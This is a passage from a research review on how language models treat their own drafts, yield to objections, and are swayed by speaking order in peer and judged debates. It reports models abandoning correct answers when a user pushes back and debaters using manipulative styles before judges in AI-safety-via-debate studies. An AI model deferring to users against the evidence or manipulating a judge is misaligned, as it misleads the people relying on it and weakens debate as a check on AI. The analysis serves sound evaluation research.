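Reasoning models often draft an answer and check it within one long response. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

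Many of these first answers were right, so the models were not wrong to confirm them. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is more worrying. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tracked the wrong answers and found that DeepSeek-R1's later checks corrected only five, all by fixing the format. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

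The researchers then took 62 of these failures, cut the reasoning just after the wrong answer and prompted the models to consider what had caused the error and what another approach would give. The prompt helped, so the models could have corrected some of the mistakes they had passed over. But the researchers used it only on cases they knew were wrong, so the experiment can't show how many right answers it would have changed to wrong ones.

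### Seeing the first answer or just answering again

A model may repeat a mistake because it can see its draft, or because it would make the same mistake anyway. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after full reasoning, and found that the reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) hid a model's wrong answers to questions about medical images and had it solve the problems again. The model got the right answer in 120 of 1,498 cases (8%), so most of these mistakes did not depend on the draft.

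Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of seeing the first answer. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed this answer or replaced it with "xx", and reported the advice of another model of stated accuracy. (The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make the advice whatever they liked.) Gemma then gave a final answer. It changed its mind at these rates:

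| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposes first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The 12% is an inference from the published averages. With no advice, the model had no new information, so that figure reflects random variation in answering again. Showing the model its own answer removed the variation and raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That answer should not have had this effect, because it adds no evidence about the city.

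Kumaran and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. The model wasn't just copying the visible answer, because when they replaced it with a wrong one in an easy task, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is good evidence of commitment in the sense used here, at least for short factual answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible.

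The same experiment also found the opposite failure, with Gemma switching too readily when its first answer was hidden. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one latitude and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 0.3/0.7, which leaves the model 63% sure of its first choice. In a two-way choice, a Bayesian should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77% for advice of 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, 92% for advice of 60% accuracy and 96% for advice of 70% accuracy. The correct thresholds are 50%, 60% and 70%. On average, Gemma changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as much after supporting advice.

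### The same text under different owners

Other researchers have kept a mistake fixed and changed whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user makes the mistake and 21% when the model itself seems to have made it, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct these errors but didn't.

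Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Typical examples in ordinary conversational datasets contain no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while typical examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced the model's blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often models miss their own natural mistakes. When Tsui presented models with real model errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is close to the 8% in *Verification Mirage*, although the two studies used very different tasks. Planted errors are also not always hard for a model to fix in its own reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that many open models often corrected such errors, including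 models without training in long reasoning.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied ratings instead of corrections. Models wrote patches to fix software problems and then rated whether the patches were correct. When each patch appeared in a fresh context, models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply, mainly because failing patches got higher ratings. More reasoning did not reliably help.

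In a related test, telling the model in a fresh context that it had written the patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was also much weaker when a different model had written the patch, even if the conversation made it look like the rater's own. So a label alone doesn't explain the bias. A label did make a large difference in Kumaran's experiment, but the tasks differ too much to say why the results don't match.

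Song's results only mildly support the obvious remedy of reviewing in a fresh session. Fresh reviews scored 28.6% and single reviews in the same session 27.1% on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. That difference could easily be chance. A second review in the same session, with the first still in the context, scored only 21.7%. The study was small, and Song had to drop one run whose records could not be verified. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) studied ordinary conversations and found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries mostly preserved quality. Keeping the full replies sometimes carried old errors into new answers.

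### "Who Flips?"

The studies so far mostly concern how a model treats its own draft. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how a model responds to a full argument against its answer. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. In one session, they had a model argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a fresh session, the same model or a different one answered the question normally. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument, said that the argument supported another choice, and asked the question again.

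The table gives the percentage of each model's correct answers that it then abandoned. The first two columns average over all four argument lengths. The last two use only ten-sentence arguments with no stated author.

| Model | Own argument, no label | Own argument, labelled as its own | Own argument, ten sentences | Other models' arguments, ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
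| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 55.7 | 50.2 | 48.6 |

The model reading an argument accounted for 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, compared with 12.0% for the model that wrote it. On average, other models' arguments were no more persuasive than a model's own. But the three most stable models also wrote the most persuasive arguments, which flipped other models at least 57% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama-3.1-8B's. Part of this gap arises because each average excludes the writer itself, so Llama-3.1-8B's average leaves out the model that is easiest to flip.

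For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues also picked the argument that had flipped the most models. These arguments flipped 61.5% of right answers on average, up from 50.2%. Some increase was guaranteed because they chose and tested the arguments on the same models.

One-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%. For the most fragile models, the presence of an objection seems to matter more than its content. Average flip rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. A decision about Mill Street is more like a moral dispute than a math problem, so a model's recommendation on it may be easy to overturn.

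Labelling the argument as the model's own raised the flip rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average. But in Kumaran's experiment, a model was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was presented as its own. Both results would follow if models give more weight to text they identify as their own, whether it is the first answer or an argument against it.

The researchers did not test models that read the wrong argument before answering, so the experiment can't show whether the argument was more persuasive because it came second. A model that is easily misled might be misled in either order. The researchers also didn't compare the argument with irrelevant text. They counted only changes away from right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which might have helped the models recognize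 that the arguments were wrong.

The protocol isn't a critique loop either, because the writer argued for the wrong option in a separate session, where no draft could narrow its objections. The flip rates measure what happens at the revision step, once a strong objection has been written.

### Why one loop can show both failures

Whether a model keeps or changes its draft may depend mainly on whether the critic writes an objection. A critic that sees its own draft may approve it, giving the reviser no reason to change it. But if the critic objects, perhaps only because the prompt asked for problems, the reviser may treat the objection as strong new evidence.

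Suppose the critic objects to wrong drafts with probability f and to right ones with probability g. The reviser gives way to an objection with probability u, and when the draft was wrong, the new answer is right with probability k. Then

change in accuracy = u × [(1 − a) × f × k − a × g]

For a = 0.8, f = 0.3, g = 0.15, u = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the loop keeps 76% of the wrong drafts and abandons 12% of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72.8%. The same model can seem too resistant to criticism or too easily swayed by it, depending on whether an observer looks only at the wrong drafts or only at the right ones.

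Making the reviser accept fewer objections would not turn this loss into a gain. Halving u halves the loss, but the loop then keeps 88% of the wrong drafts. Whether the loop helps or hurts depends on how well the critic tells right drafts from wrong ones, which is why loops do so well on logical conditions that a model can check one by one. This assumes that the reviser accepts sound and unsound objections equally often, and a reviser that could tell them apart would do better.

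The two failures can also mask each other. In Kumaran's experiment, after opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden but 0.09 too high when it was visible. The second error is small because two large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the model can look fairly well calibrated.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad that guards against both. A verifier reports the errors in a solution, a further step deletes mistaken objections, and the system accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times. If each check independently missed a real error 20% of the time, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent. Requiring repeated passes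 also rejects more sound solutions. If the verifier wrongly objected to 10% of sound solutions each time, only 59% of them would pass all five checks.

### Order, self-preference and deference to the user

A model may stick to its draft because of self-preference, a tendency to favour its own output wherever it appears, rather than because of the order of the text. It may favour its output because the style is familiar or because the answer is better. Khullar's result is not self-preference in this sense, because the ratings were of the same patch in different contexts. To test for self-preference on Mill Street, the council could show a fresh copy of the model its own recommendation beside another model's, without names and in both orders.

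A model that drops its draft may be deferring to the user. Many loops send the request for criticism as a user message, and a model trained to please people may take it as a sign that they are unhappy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) examined this by comparing how often models accepted an argument when a user raised it as a rebuttal and when it appeared side by side with the model's original answer. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, models often gave in to the user in conversation even when they could pick the right answer when they saw both side by side.

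That comparison shows that the content of the rebuttal was not the whole cause, but it changes two things at once, because the objection in the conversation comes from a user and arrives after the model has answered. An experimenter could separate the two with the test for commitment, by sending the same user message to a copy of the model that had not yet answered. If that copy accepted the objection just as often, deference to the user would be the better explanation.

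## Peer debate experiments

Unlike a model reasoning alone, an agent in a peer debate may read an opposing answer before writing its own. Xu and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether this matters, moving one agent from the front of the speaking order to the back while keeping the agents, questions and rules the same.

### A strong agent and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Each team had one agent running the stronger model of a pair and two running the weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote over their last answers decided the result. Working alone, the strong models answered 62.3% of questions correctly on average and the weak ones 41.3%.

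As defined earlier, a side's influence is how often its solo answer prevails when the two sides' solo answers differ and the debate ends on one of them. This was the case for about 45% of the questions. The results, in percent, were:

| Question set | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21 | 63.15 | 75.00 | 73.90 |
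| GPQA Diamond | 74.75 | 53.63 | 60.71 | 58.59 |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06 | 45.23 | 53.95 | 49.30 |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35 | 73.32 | 85.45 | 83.95 |
| Average | 79.84 | 58.83 | 68.78 | 66.43 |

The strong agent had more influence from first place than from last in all 40 combinations of model pair and question set, but the size of the difference varied widely. When Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, its influence was 80% from first place and 22% from last. Against two copies of Mistral Small on AQuA-RAT, its influence was between 61% and 62% from both places.

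Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 combinations and lower in eight. The 21-point shift in influence on 45% of the questions moved roughly nine questions in every hundred from the weak side's answer to the strong agent's. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points on average, because on some of those questions both answers were wrong and on others the weak model had been right.

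Speaking first is an advantage but doesn't decide the debate. The strong agent still won 59% of the disagreements when it spoke last, although the weak agents had two of the three votes. In each of those wins, at least one weak agent must have ended up with the strong agent's answer.

The advantage of speaking first also depended on how much better the strong model was. For each extra percentage point by which the strong model outscored the weak one when each worked alone, its influence from last place rose by 0.90 points and the advantage of speaking first shrank by 0.39 points. At a gap of 31 points, ten above the average, the fitted line gives an influence of 85% from first place and 68% from last. Extrapolated to equally good models, the line gives a lone agent 69% from first place and 40% from last. Some of the pairs tested were close to this case, with gaps of only about eight points.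 The size of the gap did not significantly affect how much accuracy fell when the strong agent spoke last.

### First, or before a majority forms?

The strong agent's two positions differ in more than order. When it speaks last, it has just read two messages from copies of the same model, usually with the same answer. When it speaks first, the next agent reads only one opposing answer. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from the strong agent facing a majority. Xu and colleagues call the effect "first-speaker bias", but they did not test teams of two or put the strong agent in the middle, so the name may overstate the role of speaking first.

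One example shows how a correct answer can get lost in a debate. The question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose thickness too, without mentioning the shaft's diameter, and all three agents kept that answer to the end.

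This is a very simple case of crowding out, because no agent gave the right answer during the debate. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their results, so it can't show how often this happens. They could measure the frequency by comparing the strong agent's first message in each debate with the answer it gave alone.

### Making the strong agent stubborn

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the strong agent's influence when it spoke last, using prompts based on the Big Five, a standard model of human personality. The prompt for low agreeableness told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. When only the strong agent received it, that agent's influence rose by 9.55 points and the team's accuracy by 1.64. This recovered a little under half of the influence lost by speaking last and about 70% of the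 lost accuracy. A prompt for high agreeableness reduced influence by 11.07 points and accuracy by 5.13.

Giving the strong agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. Making the weak agents agreeable raised the strong agent's influence by another 3.76 points but left accuracy unchanged. Combining agreeable weak agents with a disagreeable strong one raised the strong agent's influence to 71.4%, but accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1% when only the strong agent had a prompt. The weak agents were sometimes right, and a team that always defers to the strong agent loses those correct answers.

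Prompts about extraversion had a less predictable effect. Whichever side received them lost three to four points of influence, whether the prompts asked for high or low extraversion. High extraversion mainly made the messages longer.

The researchers tested these prompts only with the strong agent last, so the results don't show that low agreeableness corrects an order effect. A stubborn agent would probably gain influence from any position. The remedy also requires knowing which agent is stronger, and a developer who knows that could let the stronger agent speak first, which gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8%).

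The gain in accuracy may depend on telling the agent outright to hold its position. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt that told agents only to have low agreeableness, without the instruction to resist updating. The strong agent's influence was 82.7% and accuracy was 74.2%, compared with averages of 80.4% and 74.4% for the same pair without any personality prompt.

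### Reordering finished viewpoints

Zhang and colleagues varied presentation order instead. In their main tests, ten copies of a model answered a question independently. A program then listed the answers and their reasoning in a prompt, and each copy updated its answer once. The researchers arranged the list in a fixed order, at random, with all the correct answers first, or with them all last. Because each copy updated only once, these tests kept the two kinds of order separate.

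Putting the correct answers last, an arrangement called "Truth Last", usually helped. Compared with ordinary debate, it raised accuracy on puzzles about the order of a set of objects from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 70.4% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o mini. (One sentence in the paper names "Truth First" as the best arrangement, but the results and the rest of the text contradict it.) Sorting the answers could also make agents agree more than a random order did, even when the correct answers came first and accuracy fell, so agreement among agents is weak evidence that their answer is right.

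Putting the right answers last requires knowing which ones are right, so this arrangement can measure the effect of position but can't be used in practice. Zhang and colleagues' practical version puts the most widely shared answer last. It raised accuracy on the ordering puzzles by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.0 points for GPT-4o mini. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 85.2%, but this only recovered most of the accuracy lost through debate, since a simple vote over independent answers had already reached 86.8%.

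### What the appendix counts

In six appendix tables, Zhang and colleagues also report a model's accuracy as a count rises from 1 to 80. Accuracy is far higher under "Correct First" than under "Incorrect First" at low counts, and far lower at high counts. These results could easily be misread as showing that the first viewpoints have more influence in small groups and the last ones in large groups.

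The count is the number of agents' viewpoints in the prompt. The first 40 all come from one side, and the other side's viewpoints start at the 41st. With 40 or fewer viewpoints, a model under "Correct First" reads only correct ones, so its high accuracy is not due to their position.

The tables cover three ordering puzzles and two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 trials for each count. Averaged over all six tables, accuracy was:

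| Viewpoints in the prompt | Correct block first | Wrong block first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from the first side only | 92% | 2% |
| 40, then 10 from the other side | 34% | 53% |
| 40, then 20 from the other side | 17% | 71% |
| 40, then 40 from the other side | 6% | 83% |

Only the last row compares blocks of equal size, and in that row the later block had more influence in all six tables. The effect was strong enough that ten late viewpoints often outweighed 40 earlier ones in the middle rows. The data don't show the advantage shifting from early to late viewpoints as the group grows.

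Position seems to matter in short lists too. The researchers also alternated correct and wrong viewpoints, starting with a correct one. With one correct viewpoint followed by one wrong one, accuracy averaged 25%, and adding a second correct viewpoint at the end raised it to 79%. The extra viewpoint also created a majority for the right answer, so the increase can't be attributed to position alone. With only three puzzles and two small models, the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction matches the main results.

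### How both results can hold

In Xu's debates, an agent that speaks last may abandon its answer before stating it. If it does state its answer, speaking last should help, because its message is the most recent one when the next round begins.

A small model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose one agent would close Mill Street and speaks first, while another would leave it open. After reading the first message, the second agent drops its own answer with probability c. If it states its answer instead, the group adopts the later of the two answers with probability r. The first speaker's answer then wins with probability

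c + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

If c is 0.6 and r is 0.7, the first speaker wins 72% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72), even though the group favours the later answer when both are stated. If the agents write their answers before reading each other's, c is zero, and the answer listed first wins only 30% of the time. With r at 0.7, the first speaker has the advantage whenever c is above about 0.29.

The explanation is untested because nobody has reported c for these debates. GPT-4o mini took part in both studies, which makes it less likely that a difference between models explains everything. Such a difference still could, because in Xu's teams GPT-4o mini always played the weak side against a Gemini model.

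### Varying the two orders separately

An experiment could test this explanation by having agents write their opening messages in three ways: in turn with the strong agent first, in turn with the strong agent last, and independently. Fresh copies of the models would then read each set of messages in both orders and choose an answer. Each letter in the table stands for the share of these readers who choose the answer the strong model gives when answering alone, on questions where the two models disagree.

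| How the agents wrote the messages | Strong agent's message shown first | Strong agent's message shown last |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, strong agent first | A | B |
| In turn, strong agent last | C | D |
| Independently | E | F |

As with the council's lists, comparing two letters in the same row measures the effect of presentation order, and comparing A with C, or B with D, measures the effect of generation order. Xu and colleagues roughly compare A with D, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison is close to E with F. If the explanation above is right, B should exceed A and F should exceed E, because readers favour the later message. A should also exceed C, because speaking first protects the strong agent's answer.

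The researchers would again have to remove phrases that reveal the order. They should also test teams of two, and teams of three with the strong agent in the middle, to separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing a majority.

A second version would test complete debates. The agents would speak in the usual order, but half the teams would see the history with the newest message at the top. If early speakers kept their advantage in those teams too, the position of their messages on the page could not be the main reason for it.

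### Political debates in all six orders

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tracked the effect of speaking order over a longer exchange in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*. Their three agents, all running Llama 3.2, played a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. The agents gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated how strongly each statement agreed with a proposal, such as stricter gun laws, on a scale from 1 to 7.

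The researchers ran the debates in all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. The effect was mostly in the opening statements and first rounds, where all the agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether the neutral agent or one of the partisans had spoken first.

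This might mean that a long debate gradually weakens the first speaker's influence. But the Republican agents tended to drift towards the Democrats' positions during these debates, and announcing the closing statement shifted their attitudes further. A general drift towards the model's own leaning could erase early differences, whatever the agents said to each other. Bandaru and colleagues don't report how large the order effects were, and finding no clear difference at the end doesn't show that the endings were equivalent.

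The assigned roles may explain why order mattered less at the end of these debates than in Xu's. An agent playing a Republican has a reason to disagree in every round, so an early speech by the Democrat can't keep the Republican case out of the debate for long. Xu's agents were free to agree, and once all three had done so, none had a reason to reopen the question. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating Xu's experiment with each agent required to defend its solo answer for the first two rounds.

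### When every agent answers first

In Du and colleagues' original peer debates, each agent wrote an answer before reading the others, so no first speaker could influence those opening answers. Order may still matter afterwards, through the arrangement of the answers in the prompt or through later turns. Xu and colleagues did not test a version with independent first answers, so it is unknown how much of their 21-point effect would disappear under that design.

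An early result suggests that a strong model can debate a weaker one under this procedure with little loss of accuracy. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) mainly studied debates in which models exchange numerical representations instead of words, with ordinary debates as a baseline. In one ordinary debate experiment, Llama 2 70B and the weaker LLaMA-65B answered arithmetic questions independently, then revised their answers twice after seeing each other's. The stronger model's accuracy hardly changed, from 73.0% to 72.0%, while the weaker one's rose from 32.5% to 60.5%. The experiment didn't include a version in which the weaker model spoke first, so it doesn't show that answering independently kept the stronger model's accuracy from falling.

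Writing an answer first may also make an agent harder to persuade. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian measured the probability that two open models gave their chosen option before and after stating it. It rose from 45.9% to 93.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 77.7% to 98.7% for Inkling. Some of this rise may reflect the reasoning behind the stated answer, since the models had to respond without thinking during these measurements. Even so, when agents first answer independently, each agent's commitment to its own answer may partly replace the first speaker's influence.

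Qian had agents debate 50 survey questions about politics and society, none of which has a correct answer. The agents worked in groups of two or three, made up of copies of one model, models from one family, or models from different families. At each turn, Qian told them to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone. Qian measured how much agents said they agreed, how much their text agreed, whether they changed their answers at each turn, how strongly they held those answers, and whether their final answers matched their first ones.

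Tone had a large effect on what the agents said. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones, and a separate model that read the replies mostly confirmed these labels. But the agents rarely changed their answers. In groups of two, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns. Across the different kinds of group, 92.2% to 96.6% of final options matched the initial ones.

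Many of the agents had little to disagree about, so these figures don't prove that they were stubborn. Even without an instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies. Qian therefore ran a further test, privately instructing one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. The agents facing this opposition changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

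The opposition did weaken one model's agreement with what it had written. Qian asked models to rate their own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.76 after neutral filler text, 6.26 after an ordinary reply and 5.54 after a forced objection. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.99 to 6.79 after a forced objection. An argument can evidently weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its answer.

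Qian did not run the test for commitment on copies that had not yet answered, so the objections may just have been unconvincing. The opposing agent had to argue for a side it had not chosen. Qian also suggests that agents with the same information rarely have anything new to tell each other. In one debate, an agent changed its answer after the other pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question in a way the first had not considered.

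When agents almost never switch answers, a vote at the end of the debate gives nearly the same result as a vote on their first answers, so neither the first speaker nor the discussion has much effect. Other models switched much more readily, including many in Nikeghbal and colleagues' tests and the weak agents in Xu's debates, which often adopted the strong agent's answer. Those studies used mostly older models and questions with an official right answer, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

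### How current the models are

Most of these experiments used small or inexpensive models, and all the models are behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

| Study | Models | Compared with late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Strong: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash. Weak: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small, Ministral 14B | Low-cost models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 |
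| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Qwen-Turbo, Qwen-Plus, GLM-4-Flash, GLM-4-FlashX, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (7B and 14B) | Several generations behind |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Llama 3.2 in the six-order test, with Mistral 7B as rater | Several generations behind, and small even when new |
| Pham and colleagues | LLaMA-65B and Llama 2 70B in the debate described above | Of historical interest |
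| Qian | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling | Released in 2026, but OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 with a newer generation |

These experiments leave open how large the first-speaker effect is in today's best systems, because the only study here with recent models did not compare speaking orders. Zhang's results do not establish that stronger models are less sensitive to position. On questions about geometric shapes, Qwen-Plus and the distilled 7B model both scored 65.2% in ordinary debate, but putting the correct answers last raised Qwen-Plus by only 4.4 points and the distilled model by 24.4. Qwen-Plus may have gained less because its ten copies made the same mistakes more often, and reordering can help only if at least one agent has the right answer.

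Models that get better at reading fixed evidence may still be affected by speaking order. Igoe and colleagues found that recent models gave almost the same weight to a finding wherever it appeared, but those models did not have to decide whether to state their own answer after reading someone else's. In Xu's debates, the advantage of speaking first was largest when the models were close in ability. Developers often build a team from copies of one model, so the effect could be large in such teams even if the model is very capable.

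## Judged debate experiments

In Xu's peer debates, a first speaker could win by persuading the other agents before they had stated their own answers. In a judged debate, each debater has to defend its answer to the end, so the first speaker can't win this way. Speaking order can still affect what the debaters write and how the judge reads it. One experiment with human judges suggests that speaking first helps, and one with an AI judge suggests that speaking second does, but both experiments have design problems that could explain much of the effect.

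### People judging detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, without seeing the story, and judged which suspect was guilty. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. The sides took turns, each giving an account of the facts, then an accusation, then a rebuttal.

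People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers gave one side a manipulative style, such as needless jargon. The gap was wider in debates without manipulation (75% versus 32%), though only 72 people read those.

The researchers fixed the content of each speech in advance, which suggests that the gap is mostly an effect of presentation order. However, they used only four stories and never varied the speaking order within a story, so differences between the stories could also produce a gap. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gap, 11.6 to 31.5 points, is well above zero but does not rule out this explanation.

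The table shows how often judges picked the real culprit in each story. The figures for human judges cover only the two thirds who explained their verdicts. The AI judges are six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that read the same debates. Their figures come from adding up the published verdicts.

| Story | Side accusing the real culprit | People correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
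| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Spoke first | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Spoke first | 66% | 34% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Spoke second | 51% | 71% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Spoke second | 29% | 56% |

People did best on the two stories in which the true side spoke first. If order made no difference and the stories only varied in difficulty, this would still happen one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two stories out of four. The stories do seem to vary in difficulty, since people's accuracy on the last two differs by 22 points even though the order was the same in both.

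One likely reason the true side lost more often in the two stories where it spoke second is that it had less persuasive evidence in them. In "The Diamond Necklace", the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, and the others were right 4 times out of 16. People cited physical evidence only three times in total in the two stories where the true side spoke second, so the speaking order may not be why it lost more often there.

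The AI judges' results complicate this explanation. If the true side had a stronger case in the first two stories, the models should have done better on them too, but they were correct less often on those stories (43%) than on the other two (63%). The researchers had used these models to select the manipulated debates, which might distort the figures. However, the four unmanipulated debates show the same pattern, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Four stories are too few to tell whether order affects people and models in opposite ways or whether different kinds of evidence sway them.

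The paper also reports that people chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. These figures count the same tendency in another way, so they don't separately confirm it, even though the researchers manipulated both sides of every story. In these four stories, people leaned towards whichever side spoke first, which raises the first figure and lowers the second, whatever caused the leaning.

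A better experiment would show half of each story's readers the debate with the speakers in reverse order. With 369 participants, this would measure the effect of speaking order for these four stories to within about 10 points. Testing more stories would then show whether the effect holds in general.

One manipulation tested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives, by having one side keep returning to the facts from its own opening statement. This moved verdicts towards that side by 9.2 points, but the result was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.4 to 20.4). All four manipulations together moved verdicts by 8.6 points, which was significant. Even a clear anchoring result would be weak evidence about speaking order, because the manipulation changed neither the order nor the opening statements. It tested whether a side gains by building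 its later arguments around its opening, which either speaker can do.

### A second speaker's advantage

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that language models judging two chatbot answers can favour one because of where it appears in the order. Khan and colleagues found that this bias can appear even without any arguments, so it doesn't show whether a debater gains by hearing the other side first.

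Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for that advantage. Four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. Each debater had three turns. In the sequential version, the second speaker could answer an opposing speech in all three rounds, while the first speaker could do so only in the last two and had no chance to answer the final speech.

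The second speaker won more than half of the 290 debates in each of the six pairings of models. The advantage was too large for chance to plausibly explain in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

However, the second speaker may also have had the easier answer to defend. The first speaker chose its answer, leaving the other to the second speaker. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own beliefs. Debaters often chose the answer that this imaginary judge would favor. The real judge was not given this persona and was told to be objective.

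For example, a model might read that the judge is vindictive and so choose to defend an act of revenge. The second speaker would then defend the more conventional answer before a judge who was not actually vindictive.

This could matter a lot, because the judge had strong leanings of its own. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both answers and the judge read the arguments in both orders, yet on average 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer. Suppose the first speaker took the less favoured answer in 60% of the sequential debates. With no order effect at all, the second speaker would still win

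0.60 × 0.845 + 0.40 × 0.155 = 57%

of the time. In 290 debates, anything above about 56% counts as statistically significant.

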